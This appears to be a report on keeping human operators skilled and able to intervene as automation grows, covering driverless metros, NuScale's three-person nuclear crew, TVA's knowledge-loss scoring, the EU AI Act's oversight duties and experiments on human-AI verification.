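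WMATA's training for the return to automatic driving included a classroom day, four hours in a simulator and a test in eight skills. It qualified operators to use the new mode and to switch out of it, which is different from maintaining their manual driving skills. In August 2024, WMATA introduced "point and call" for manual driving. Operators point at a signal, for example, and say aloud what it shows or what they are about to do. WMATA says this cuts errors by about 85%, but gives no results from its own trains.

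The rise in red-signal overruns in 2026 is only weak evidence that manual skills are fading. The regulator calls the rate statistically higher than in 2025, but with so few cases, chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about one time in nine. The regulator's preliminary findings on one overrun, in March 2026, indicate that the operator broke a rule by not asking a controller before switching to a mode that allows a train to move slowly without speed commands. An inspector then checked seven other uses of that mode and found that six operators had obtained permission. The seventh had not, when entering a side track to reverse the train.

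### Paris Line 1

Line 1 opened in 1900 and had long run at grade 2, so its drivers had much the same job as Washington's operators today. RATP, the Paris operator, introduced driverless trains on the line on 3 November 2011 and ran them alongside trains with drivers until it withdrew the last of these in December 2012. RATP could draw on its experience with Line 14, which had been driverless since it opened in 1998.

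Besides changing the trains for the conversion, RATP put doors along the platform edges at all 25 stations, working largely at night so that the line could stay open. It also installed a new control room and a signalling system in which trains report their own positions. In systems of this kind, if a train stops reporting, the software keeps the track around its last known position closed. At Fort Totten, by contrast, the system treated the track as available as soon as it stopped detecting the train.

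RATP did not make the drivers redundant. Most moved to other lines, and some trained for supervisory jobs in the control room or along the line. The unions were mainly concerned about what would happen to these drivers, and RATP negotiated their transfers and retraining in advance. RATP completed the conversion without a prolonged strike.

This settlement depended on Paris having more than a dozen other lines that still needed drivers. A hypothetical metro that employs 2,500 drivers and loses 4% of them each year has 100 vacancies a year, so it can place 200 displaced drivers within two years. A city with only one or two lines could not do this, and even Paris would find it harder with each line it converted. The drivers' unions also lost bargaining power. During the long strike over pensions that began in December 2019, Lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the network shut down or ran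 a reduced service.

When a driverless train stops in a tunnel, controllers can watch the passengers on camera, speak to them and try to restart the train remotely. If that fails, an employee goes to the train, opens a covered control desk at one end and drives it by hand. Another train can push it if it won't move under its own power. As a last resort, staff switch off the current and lead the passengers out on foot. Line 1 is 16.6 kilometres long, and its stations are about 700 metres apart on average. An employee who has reached the nearest station can therefore walk to a train stuck halfway between stations in about five minutes.

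Full automation still causes deskilling, because the employees who rescue trains seldom drive them. But it concentrates the problem in a small group, whose work RATP can arrange around drills. These employees also know when they are needed, whereas an operator in a cab has to notice when to step in.

### Is a train safer with nobody watching?

The Fort Totten collision partly supports removing the driver. The operator was alert and braked but could not prevent the crash, so her presence gave the passengers very little protection. But a driverless train using the same track circuits would also have crashed. Any gain in safety has to come from redesigning the system, and a metro can improve its train detection or install platform doors while keeping its drivers. Because RATP changed the signalling, trains, platforms and staffing together, the Paris conversion can't show how much safety came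 from removing the drivers.

Removing drivers forces the owner to deal with situations that grade 2 automation leaves to people. In Washington, the computer drives in routine conditions, and a human operator takes over for many of the awkward movements, such as reversing on a side track, where the seventh operator failed to ask permission. A driverless line has to automate that movement or send someone trained to do it.

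Evacuation is the best reason to keep someone on board. After the collision, the operator of train 214 walked back through the cars, moved passengers away from smoke, and climbed out through a side door. He reported the crash by radio, asked for the power to be cut, and went back to help the injured. A remote controller could have done some of this, but only with working equipment, and the crash had cut the power to the operator's console. According to WMSC, Metrorail has neither a reliable radio system nor enough rail traffic controllers. In December 2025 it still cut the desk covering the western end of the Orange and Silver lines from two controllers to one. Metrorail would need much stronger support on the ground and in the control room before it could take operators off its trains.

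Rare faults are a more mixed argument for keeping a driver in the cab. A person on board can smell burning or find a jammed door, and may see something that no sensor covers. But these abilities help most when there are minutes to act, and not much when a train is seconds from a collision. A person can also use them without sitting in the cab watching a computer drive.

Most older lines have open platforms, which is a further problem. Vancouver and Nuremberg run driverless trains without platform doors and use sensors to detect people on the track, so doors are not strictly necessary. If Washington did install them, each train would have to stop with its doors lined up with the platform doors. At one overrun in 3,200 stops, trains would miss the doors hundreds of times a month, and with no operator on board, controllers would have to correct every overrun remotely.

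Washington could instead aim for grade 3 and have an attendant ride with the passengers. This would keep someone on board for evacuations without relying on them to catch a failure in the last seven seconds. It would save little on wages, and WMATA would first have to protect the track and make the trains stop reliably. Until then, operators are useful at stations and in emergencies, but passengers should not count on an operator to notice in time that the system has failed to detect a train.

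## Nuclear power plants: minimum crews and plans for retiring experts

Federal law sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift at an American nuclear power plant, whereas a metro operator can choose to run trains without staff on board. The rule dates from 1983, and the regulator has since accepted that some small, highly automated reactors can manage with fewer people. There is no similar minimum to preserve the knowledge of maintenance staff and engineers, so the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company in the south-eastern United States, devised a score to identify the people whose retirement would do the most harm.

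### Why the law fixes the number of operators

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Studies of the accident concluded that crews had to become better at recognising and diagnosing abnormal conditions.

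The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first ordered every plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by January 1980. The advisor needed an engineering degree or the equivalent and would advise the shift supervisor during an accident. In July 1983 the NRC also set minimum numbers of licensed operators to make sure plants had enough staff after Three Mile Island, according to its *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

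The regulation 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets minimum crews for nuclear plants. A site with one running reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators, who may direct the others. Two running reactors that share a control room need at least three operators and two senior operators. Each reactor that contains fuel must also have a licensed person at its controls. Inspectors can easily check a fixed number, and owners can't argue it down to save money. But the numbers suit the large reactors in use when the rule was written, and its table has no entry for more than two reactors in one control room.

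### What operators do to keep their licences

To get a licence, an operator must complete the plant's training and pass an NRC examination, part of which takes place in a simulator. To keep it active, the operator must meet a long-standing minimum of seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter. The NRC counts only shifts in which the operator carries out, and is responsible for, the duties of a post that requires a licence. Anyone who falls short must work at least 40 hours alongside a licensed operator before taking charge again.

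Operators also repeat their training in cycles of up to two years, with a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The regulations require them to pass both but set no minimum number of simulator hours.

Regular shifts keep operators familiar with the plant's everyday behaviour, and the simulator lets them practise for emergencies that almost never happen at a well-run reactor. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had worked plenty of shifts before the 2003 blackout but had no simulator training. The yearly test can also detect fading skills before operators need them in an emergency.

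### NuScale's plan: three people for twelve reactors

NuScale Power, a company in Oregon, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors, called modules, and a single control room. The 1983 rule would have required up to 12 people at the controls. Each module was to produce 50 megawatts, so the plant would have needed one operator for every 50 megawatts, compared with one for every 400 at a conventional plant with two 1,000-megawatt reactors and a crew of five.

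NuScale first proposed a crew of six, which the NRC accepted. NuScale (2021) then argued for a crew of three, in a report that includes the NRC's evaluation. One person acts as both shift manager and control room supervisor, and the other two work as reactor operators. Two of the three must hold senior licences, so that one senior operator can leave the control room while the other stays. The third person may be anywhere on the site.

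NuScale's argument depends mainly on the reactor, whose safety systems work without any action by operators in the accidents the plant must by law be designed to withstand. Operators have to act only in certain much rarer accidents, in which several safety systems fail. There are two such actions, and one person can perform either from the control room. In the most urgent case, operators have about 90 minutes to add water.

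To decide on the crew, NuScale's analysts listed the operators' tasks. For each one they considered the knowledge it required, the time available, the time it would take and the workload, and then assigned it to a post. The six-person crew had included a shift technical advisor with 32 tasks, which NuScale now had to reassign. It deleted ten, most of them duplicates, and added five by breaking tasks down further, which left 27:

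- 17 were oversight tasks that the supervisor already shared.
- 8 concerned the emergency plan. The supervisor took these on, with support from the plant's emergency organisation.
- 2 were routine notifications that the crew could postpone.

Most of the saving came from treating shared oversight as redundant. But an adviser is useful partly because they check the same things as the supervisor and may reach a different conclusion. NuScale answered that the second senior operator could provide this check. That operator is a reasonable substitute, but is less independent because they have the same training as the supervisor and are also busy operating the plant.

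### What the simulator trials measured

NuScale tested the six-person crew in 2016 and the three-person crew in May 2019. In 2019, two crews each worked through three scenarios. The participants had completed 260 hours of classes and 120 hours in the simulator for an earlier test, and they received another 34 hours of preparation.

One scenario ended in reactor core damage whatever the crew did. Another combined a serious accident in one module with problems in a second module. In the third, a fault affected every module, and the crew had to shut them down by hand. NuScale also added automation failures. The latest training had covered only 3 of the 20 events in the scenarios.

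The crews finished every task that had a time limit, with time to spare. They left one administrative task undone in one run, because they were dealing with a fault. On questions about the state of the plant they scored 97% on average. They also rated their own workload on a NASA scale from 0 to 100:

| Post | Average workload | Lowest and highest averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | 18 | 11–25 |
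| Reactor operator 1 | 21 | 15–28 |
| Reactor operator 2 | 13 | 10–15 |

The highest single rating was 80, which a supervisor gave for frustration in the scenario that the crew could not win.

Six successful runs are weak statistical evidence, because crews that failed 39% of such runs would still pass six in a row about one time in twenty. The same crews had passed the three scenarios from 2016 as a rehearsal, which strengthens the evidence a little. The better reason for confidence is that operators have little to do in this reactor.

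The low workload is reassuring for emergencies but less so for routine shifts. If workload averages between 13 and 21 out of 100 in scenarios designed to be demanding, operators will have very little to do when all twelve modules are running normally, and Bainbridge's warning about vigilance applies. The trials showed that three well-prepared people could handle a busy period, but not that they would still be alert and skilled after five quiet years, which the yearly operating test would have to check.

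### What the regulator accepted, and on what conditions

The NRC staff approved the plan in May 2021. Its advisory committee agreed that three people were enough but noted that several items would stay open until an owner applied to use the plan (NRC). The approval holds only if the design keeps the features on which NuScale based its argument: design-basis accidents require no human action, rarer accidents require only two simple actions, and displays link alarms to the right procedures.

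The crew must also stay free of certain other duties. Refuelling has its own staff, a person without a licence handles calls to outside agencies, and the three operators don't serve in the fire brigade. An owner who wants to change this has to evaluate the effect on workload first. This condition is valuable because owners could otherwise overload a small crew by adding one reasonable duty at a time.

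Dropping the shift technical advisor was more contentious, since the NRC had supported the post for decades. Unlike operators, advisors need a technical degree or a professional engineer's licence. The NRC staff decided that better operator training would not have justified the change by itself. They accepted it because the reactor was also simpler, the displays were better and there was time to call an engineer from outside the shift.

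Operators who rely on outside help may call for it too late, as NATS did with its manufacturer. A NuScale plant should therefore have a rule about when to call and whom, and operators should practise using it in the simulator.

No NuScale plant is running yet. The company's newer design, the US460, has fewer and more powerful modules. The NRC lists the staffing plan among the approved reports for this design in *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*. It also accepted NuScale's process for designing the US460 control room, but the control room itself was unfinished at the time of that review. NuScale (2025) asked the NRC in July to approve a plan for its emergency response organisation. The small crew depends on this organisation for help with the adviser's eight emergency tasks.

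### Part 53: a staffing plan instead of a fixed number

In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, as reported in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Owners can still apply under the old rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Under Part 53 an owner proposes a staffing plan that suits the design, and the NRC approves it. Applicants no longer start from a standard crew, to which NuScale had to argue for an exception.

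Part 53 divides plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" needs people to act in some accidents, and it must have senior operators to supervise the other operators. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" meets the safety criteria without human action. It can use generally licensed reactor operators, who replace the individually licensed operators of the old rules, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A generally licensed operator's licence comes from the regulation itself, so the NRC doesn't have to license each person.

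Under U.S. federal regulations (eCFR), only a licensed person may work the controls, even at a self-reliant plant. A qualified person must monitor the plant while staff operate other equipment that could change the reactor's power.

The rules also include the possibility of remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a short online summary. A remote operator could look after several small reactors, which might make them affordable for a mine or an isolated town. The operator would depend on a data link, but losing it would mainly cost money if the reactor really is safe without people. The owner would still need a standby team for repairs, and that team might be much further away than the staff who walk to a stranded train on Paris Line 1.

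All of this relies on the designers having thought of every important accident. If they missed one, the plant may have a small crew with no training for it. The NRC has partly allowed for this by stating in its guidance that the staffing plan must explain how operators can get engineering help, in all plant conditions, when neither their procedures nor their training covers a situation (NRC).

### Scoring the knowledge that could leave

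Crew rules keep enough licensed operators on shift, but they don't ensure that anyone can repair an old instrument or explain a design calculation. Federal rules also require systematic training for instrument technicians and for electrical and mechanical maintenance staff, according to the text on FindLaw. But a course can teach only what the people who wrote it know, and an expert may know much more.

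TVA had reason to worry about losing expertise. It shrank from 53,000 employees in 1980 to fewer than 12,600 in 2006, partly by encouraging people to retire, and it hired few beginners. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2008) describes a workforce with an average age of 48 and an average retirement age of 56. About a third could retire within five years. TVA's nuclear group began scoring its staff in 2000, and the rest of the company followed by 2003.

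The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* gives each employee an attrition score for how soon they will leave and a position score for how hard their knowledge is to replace. The agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, published this method in 2006 and updated it in 2017.

| Score | Attrition: expected departure | Position: knowledge and time to replace it |
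| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | This calendar year or next financial year | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years of training and experience; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third year from now | Critical, but partly documented or available at other sites; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important, but documented or known to others on site; 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth year | Covered by procedures, or not critical; less than 1 year |
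| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common; outside recruits need little extra training |

Managers multiply the two scores and look up the result:

| Total | Priority | What managers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20–25 | High priority | Act immediately, with a replacement plan and due dates |
| 16–19 | Priority | Plan how and when to replace the person |
| 10–15 | High importance | Look ahead to how the post will be filled |
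| 1–9 | Important | Review what the post does and whether it needs a replacement |

Other nuclear companies have adopted the approach. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) of Eskom, South Africa's state power company, also combines a position factor with an attrition factor.

### A pipe engineer at Sequoyah

The IAEA gives an example from TVA's Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. In November 2004, a mechanical engineer was close to leaving, which meant an attrition score of 5. The engineer was an expert in T-Pipe, a pipe-analysis program that only Sequoyah used. Few others knew it, but two people at head office had some experience with it, so the position score was 4.

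5 × 4 = 20

TVA's managers estimated that a graduate could learn the program in about six months but would need two years on the job to answer urgent questions quickly. They chose a successor and a backup, arranged an outside course in pipe analysis, and had the expert train the successor. The expert would also write a reference library, and the successor would do a trial task under the expert's direction.

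The plan came rather late, since an attrition score of 5 meant that the engineer would probably leave in less than two years. Even a successor who started at once might not finish the two years of practice before the engineer left.

Multiplying the scores makes such delays more likely. Someone with unique knowledge who expects to leave in four years scores 5 × 3 = 15, which does not call for immediate action, although a successor may need up to five years to prepare. If the same person expects to stay for at least six years, the total is 5 × 1 = 5, the same as for someone with common skills who is about to leave (1 × 5). The IAEA partly corrects for this by advising managers to make a plan for everyone with a position score of 5, whatever their total.

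### Interviews, shadowing and redesign

After a high score, a trained interviewer usually asks the expert what the organisation would miss most. The IAEA's questions cover tasks, facts and patterns. Examples include which sounds or readings seem to signal a fault but are routine, and what the expert would tell a successor if they had only one day left. The first interview produces a list, and managers choose which items to record in more detail.

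They then choose how to keep each item. A checklist or video may be enough for an explicit procedure. For tacit skills, the successor can shadow the expert, work under supervision, or take over the post before the expert leaves. An owner can also rehire retirees for short periods.

A plant owner can also make the knowledge unnecessary by changing the equipment or dropping the task. Sequoyah, for instance, could in principle have replaced T-Pipe with a program that other plants used. An owner should make such a change while the expert is still there, because somebody has to check that the new program's results match the old calculations.

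Experts may not want to share their knowledge. The IAEA notes that some regard it as their own property or fear losing their jobs once they have shared it. ČEZ, the Czech power company, offered its experts training, conference trips and financial rewards. Managers could also reassure an expert by agreeing on a retirement date and a mentoring role before the interviews begin.

Recording knowledge takes a lot of work. In 2012 and 2013, five research organisations in Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, identified more than 300 people with critical or unique knowledge, but produced only nine multimedia modules.

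### How much knowledge was at risk

Companies that used the method generally found few urgent cases. In the table, the figures for TVA come from Boyles and the rest come from the IAEA. Their definitions differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Organisation | Assessed | Most serious cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TVA, all divisions, 2007 | 11,816 positions | 12 with a total of 20 or more | 0.1% |
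| Palo Verde, Arizona, 2013 | 2,254 employees | 20 at high risk | 0.9% |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria, 2016 | 225 employees | 5 needing urgent action | 2.2% |
| South Ukraine, three departments | 1,275 employees | 30 key experts | 2.4% |

Boyles concluded that TVA had less knowledge at risk than it had suspected. This is useful because a company can plan carefully for a dozen people but not for twelve thousand. But multiplying the scores can put positions with unique knowledge in the lowest band. In 30 of TVA's 48 such positions, the holder was not expected to leave for at least five years, so those positions scored only 5.

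The jobs most at risk of losing expertise were mostly outside operations. The South Ukraine plant found the method less important for operators, who had reserves, clear procedures and systematic training, than for instrument, electrical and maintenance staff, where the need was urgent. Many of these staff were experts on particular systems and worked without clear procedures. Kozloduy likewise found the greatest risks in maintenance, radiation protection, equipment testing and middle management. This suggests that strict rules for operators work, and that owners should apply some of the same rules to maintenance staff.

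There is much less evidence that the plans preserve knowledge. At Palo Verde, the number of people at high risk rose from 10 in 2009 to 36 in 2010, then fell to 20 by 2013. The plant's overall performance rating improved to "excellent", but the plant was improving its training at the same time, and many other things affect such a rating. The TVA figures date from several years after scoring began, and there are no earlier figures for comparison.

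The IAEA says that putting the method into practice "is often a weak point". It suggests counting a programme as successful if, for example, staff complete more than 80% of the plans. But a completed plan doesn't prove that the successor can do the job. An owner could test this by giving the successor a problem that the expert once solved and comparing their answers. The trial task at Sequoyah was a partial test of this kind.

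### Knowledge that nobody knows is missing

The IAEA warns that managers tend to give high scores to good performers, even when others could do the same work, and recommends reviewing the scores as a group. A group can correct an exaggerated score, but it may miss knowledge that none of the managers know about, such as how a quiet technician has compensated for a faulty gauge for years.

Experts can overlook their own ingrained knowledge too, and some knowledge is no longer held by anyone. NATS could not have scored the lost safeguard in its flight-plan software, because nobody there knew it had existed. The method also treats knowledge as belonging to individuals, so it can miss knowledge that is split between two departments.

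An owner could find some of these gaps by sending an expert away for a month, a few years before retirement, and having colleagues write down every question they would have asked the expert. The list would probably include things that neither the expert nor the managers had thought of, but it would miss problems that arise once in ten years. To find those, the owner could go through past breakdowns and ask who solved each one and whether anyone else could do it now. Successors who learn a solution may still forget it without practice, as the apprentices at the Dutch storm surge barriers did, so the owner would need to repeat the exercise every few years.

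## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to keep humans able to intervene

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to the harm it could do. Where AI protects essential infrastructure, suppliers must build systems that people can oversee, and the organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them. Unlike American nuclear law, the Act sets no crew size or minimum number of shifts. The infrastructure duties apply from 2 December 2027, and they cover fewer systems than they first appear to.

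### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I can also be high-risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The supplier determines the intended purpose. A system intended solely to improve efficiency, for example, has no safety function.

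The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are narrower still. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), they require a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. An AI pressure sensor in a water network and software that looks for anomalies in critical grid functions both qualify. Software that forecasts electricity demand does not qualify if other systems handle safety. A robot that patrols a heating plant but can only detect problems does not qualify either.

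The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also limit the category to organisations that a government has designated as "critical entities". The same AI system could therefore be high-risk at a city's waterworks but not at a small town's, where a single operator may have nobody to ask for help. This reading could change, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

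Annex III covers the supply of water but not protection against floods, so the Maeslant barrier would not be on the list even if AI ran it. Rail and civil aviation come under a part of Annex I to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Union expects the laws for those sectors to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 in due course. These include Article 14, on designing systems for oversight, but not Article 26, on the people who oversee them. Existing licences for train drivers and air traffic controllers partly fill that gap. Metros seem to fall outside both lists, because the EU rail directive named in Annex I excludes them and Annex III mentions only road traffic.

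### The dates now in force

The infrastructure duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union adopted it in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I.

McCann FitzGerald explain that systems already in use before the first of these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a supplier that sells one unit in November 2027 could keep selling identical units to private utilities for years.

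### Article 14: what the system must allow people to do

Article 14 applies to the supplier. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The supplier can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the user to carry out. Article 14 lists five things that a system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

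Human overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. At K-water, that would include knowing that the dosing models' few years of data may not cover a rare flood.

They must remain aware of automation bias. This is probably the weakest requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still accept a wrong figure when tired.

They must be able to interpret the output correctly. K-water's AI would have had difficulty meeting this requirement, because its operators reportedly struggled to understand the reasons for its recommendations.

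Human overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing an output can't always undo its physical effects. An operator can reverse a pump setting but can't retrieve water that has already reached people's taps.

Finally, they must be able to intervene or to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. In infrastructure, switching a system off is often unsafe. If a waterworks stops adding chlorine but keeps pumping, it supplies water that may carry disease.

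The Act does not require a person to approve every decision. As Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, it does not prohibit fully automated operation. A standby team could be enough for some systems, while others need a human verifier.

### Article 26: whom the user must assign

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it becomes dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months.

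The word "authority" matters. The NATS engineer who knew most about the flight-plan software was not allowed to change the live system. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, creating an illusion of control. They also stress that oversight must be explicitly assigned to someone. On this view, a utility can't satisfy Article 26 just by always having somebody in the control room.

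### An invented case: chlorine at a waterworks

Suppose a waterworks serves 200,000 people, and its government has designated it a critical entity. In 2028 it buys an AI system to set its chlorine dose. At night, one operator is on duty and a process engineer is on call at home.

It is not entirely certain that the Act's high-risk duties would apply to an AI system that controls chlorine dosing. Chlorine kills germs, so the supplier can hardly deny that the system reduces a risk to health. But the draft guidelines focus on protecting the infrastructure itself, and an introductory passage in the Act describes safety components as things the infrastructure doesn't need to function, whereas a waterworks does need chlorine dosing. A system that doses coagulant would be harder still to classify, because its supplier could describe it as a way to save chemicals. The better reading would include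 both systems, since the definition covers a component's failure as well as its purpose, and the failure of either could make people ill.

If the duties apply, the night operator is the natural person to oversee individual doses, and the engineer can review the system's performance weekly. The table shows what the operator would have to be able to do and what would be convincing evidence that they can do it.

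| Article 14 | What the operator must be able to do | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand and monitor | Recognise unfamiliar water and a drifting sensor | Finds false readings planted during drills |
| Resist automation bias | Judge a dose independently | Writes down a dose before seeing the AI's, with good results over a year |
| Interpret | Tell whether a high dose reflects the water or a faulty sensor | Explains a set of past doses, some of them wrong |
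| Override | Choose and set a dose by hand, without asking permission | Doses by hand for a whole shift |
| Stop | Switch to a fixed safe dose, or close the outlet | Does so in time in an unannounced drill |

The time the operator has to intervene depends on the plant. If the tank after the chlorine is added holds 2,000 cubic metres and 1,000 flow out every hour, water spends about two hours in it on average. Suppose the operator needs 10 minutes to notice a wrong dose, 20 to confirm it with a test and 15 to correct it. The total of 45 minutes leaves a reasonable margin, even though some water passes through faster than average. If the operator first has to wait 90 minutes for the engineer to arrive, the total is 135 minutes, and badly treated water is already on its way to customers. The night operator therefore needs the competence and the authority to act alone.

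Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. At the second, the person catches errors and decides whether to override them. At the highest, people intervene only when the AI is wrong, and the two together do better than either alone. A successful stop drill shows that the operator can take over, but testing whether the operator can catch a wrong dose that the AI presents as normal requires planted errors.

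The utility would need many drills. An operator who finds ten planted faults out of ten could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. If eight operators each find all ten, the group's 80 successes imply a miss rate below about 4%. An operator's licence or a certificate from the supplier's course would be much weaker evidence, because neither involves finding this system's mistakes at this plant.

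### Competence without practice

Article 26 arguably creates a continuing duty to have competent overseers. An operator who once passed a course but has since forgotten how to set a dose no longer meets that standard. But the Act doesn't require a minimum amount of practice or regular tests, and it doesn't oblige the utility to keep anyone able to run the process by hand.

This gap is serious because automation takes away operators' practice, as Bainbridge warned, and the right to override the AI is of little use if nobody on duty can choose a better chlorine dose. An operator who adjusted the chlorine five times a shift made about 900 decisions in a year of 180 shifts. If the AI took over and the operator made only one decision in a monthly exercise, that number would fall to 12.

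The Act's general duty on AI literacy won't close the gap either, because it concerns knowledge of AI, and an operator can understand a machine-learning model well while forgetting how to treat water. The duty originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to support the development of that knowledge, and the European Union specified that they need not guarantee any particular level.

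One could fairly reply that a law for everything from traffic lights to power grids can't prescribe drills and should leave the details to technical standards, but the European standards are late. Two existing international documents suggest what standards can contribute. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how to observe an AI system, transfer control to a person and verify that control is possible. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions, including conventional safeguards around AI-controlled equipment. At the waterworks, one such safeguard would be a simple device that cuts off the chlorine above a fixed limit, even if the operator is asleep.

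Standards of this kind mostly describe equipment, so they can let an operator take over without ensuring that the operator can do the job well. But the Act offers a way to require practice. Article 14 lets the supplier specify oversight measures for the user to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the user to follow the supplier's instructions. If the instructions called for one shift of manual dosing a month, the utility would have to schedule it. Suppliers have little commercial reason to tell customers to switch their product off, so the requirement would probably have to come from a standard or from the utility's own purchasing contract.

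### Grading oversight by speed and stakes

Another reply is that oversight can vary with the decision, so people don't need to be equally skilled at everything. Sharma and Pursiainen describe four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure. The last column of the table shows how they would apply to the invented waterworks.

| Mode | The person's role | Suitable for | At the waterworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
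| Out of the loop | None in routine operation | Decisions too fast for people, such as stabilising a grid | Cutting off an obvious overdose |
| On the loop | Watches, and can override or take control | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | Routine changes to the dose |
| In the loop | Must approve an action before it happens | Restoring service and other high-consequence decisions | Resuming supply after contamination |
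| In command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and unexpected events | Deciding whether to tell a city to boil its water |

A single plant can use several modes at once and switch between them. This fits Article 14, which already makes oversight depend on risk, autonomy and context. It also suits power grids, where operators had time to act before the blackout in Ohio but not in the last minute before the one in Spain.

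Grading matches people to the decisions they have time for, but it does not preserve their skills. Operators on the loop, a role Sharma and Pursiainen label "passive", get the least practice, yet they may have to approve a restart or manage a crisis when something goes wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen sensibly call for substantial investment in simulation-based training, exercises and operator experience, but their argument is conceptual and they do not test how much of each would be enough.

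A regulator could include manual practice in the grading. For each function that a person only watches, the utility would state how often someone performs it by hand and how the utility measures the result. At the waterworks, the monthly shift of manual dosing would count as practice and cost very little because the operator is already there.

### New York's inquiry into AI at utilities

New York State is examining AI more broadly than the EU but requires less. On 17 September 2026 its Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, opened an inquiry into how electric, gas and water companies use AI. Walton (2026) called this an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, but the order only starts an investigation and contains no results. The regulators cited "growing dependency" as a risk but had not yet measured how dependent the utilities were.

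Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, which includes the article, reports that the order gave each utility 60 days, or until mid-November, to file a complete inventory of its AI uses and its policies and procedures. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Its concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and specify whether they use generative AI or older kinds of machine learning.

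Most of the known uses of AI are outside the control room. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service and inspections. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data for managing vegetation near its lines. Under the EU's draft guidelines, many such tools would probably count as merely supportive. But overgrown trees helped cause the 2003 blackout, so a tool that overlooks a tree can have serious consequences even if it doesn't operate any switches.

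New York's order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A supplier therefore couldn't keep a dosing system out of the inventory by calling it an efficiency tool, as it might try in Europe. But an inventory doesn't require anyone to be able to override or stop the system. The commission could learn much more about dependency by also asking, in the twice-yearly reports, who at the utility could still do the task without the AI and when they last did it.

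## Arguments and experiments on keeping human verifiers

The EU's AI Act relies on the idea that a competent person who can override a machine makes its decisions safer. Experiments support this only in part. On average, people do better with an AI's help than without it, but a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. How much a verifier helps a utility depends on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors the verifier catches, and how often the verifier overrules a correct decision.

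### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. Measured by Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

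The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54. In more than 95% of these systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as a human verifier does. The analysis includes a good illustration, in which researchers used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

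| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

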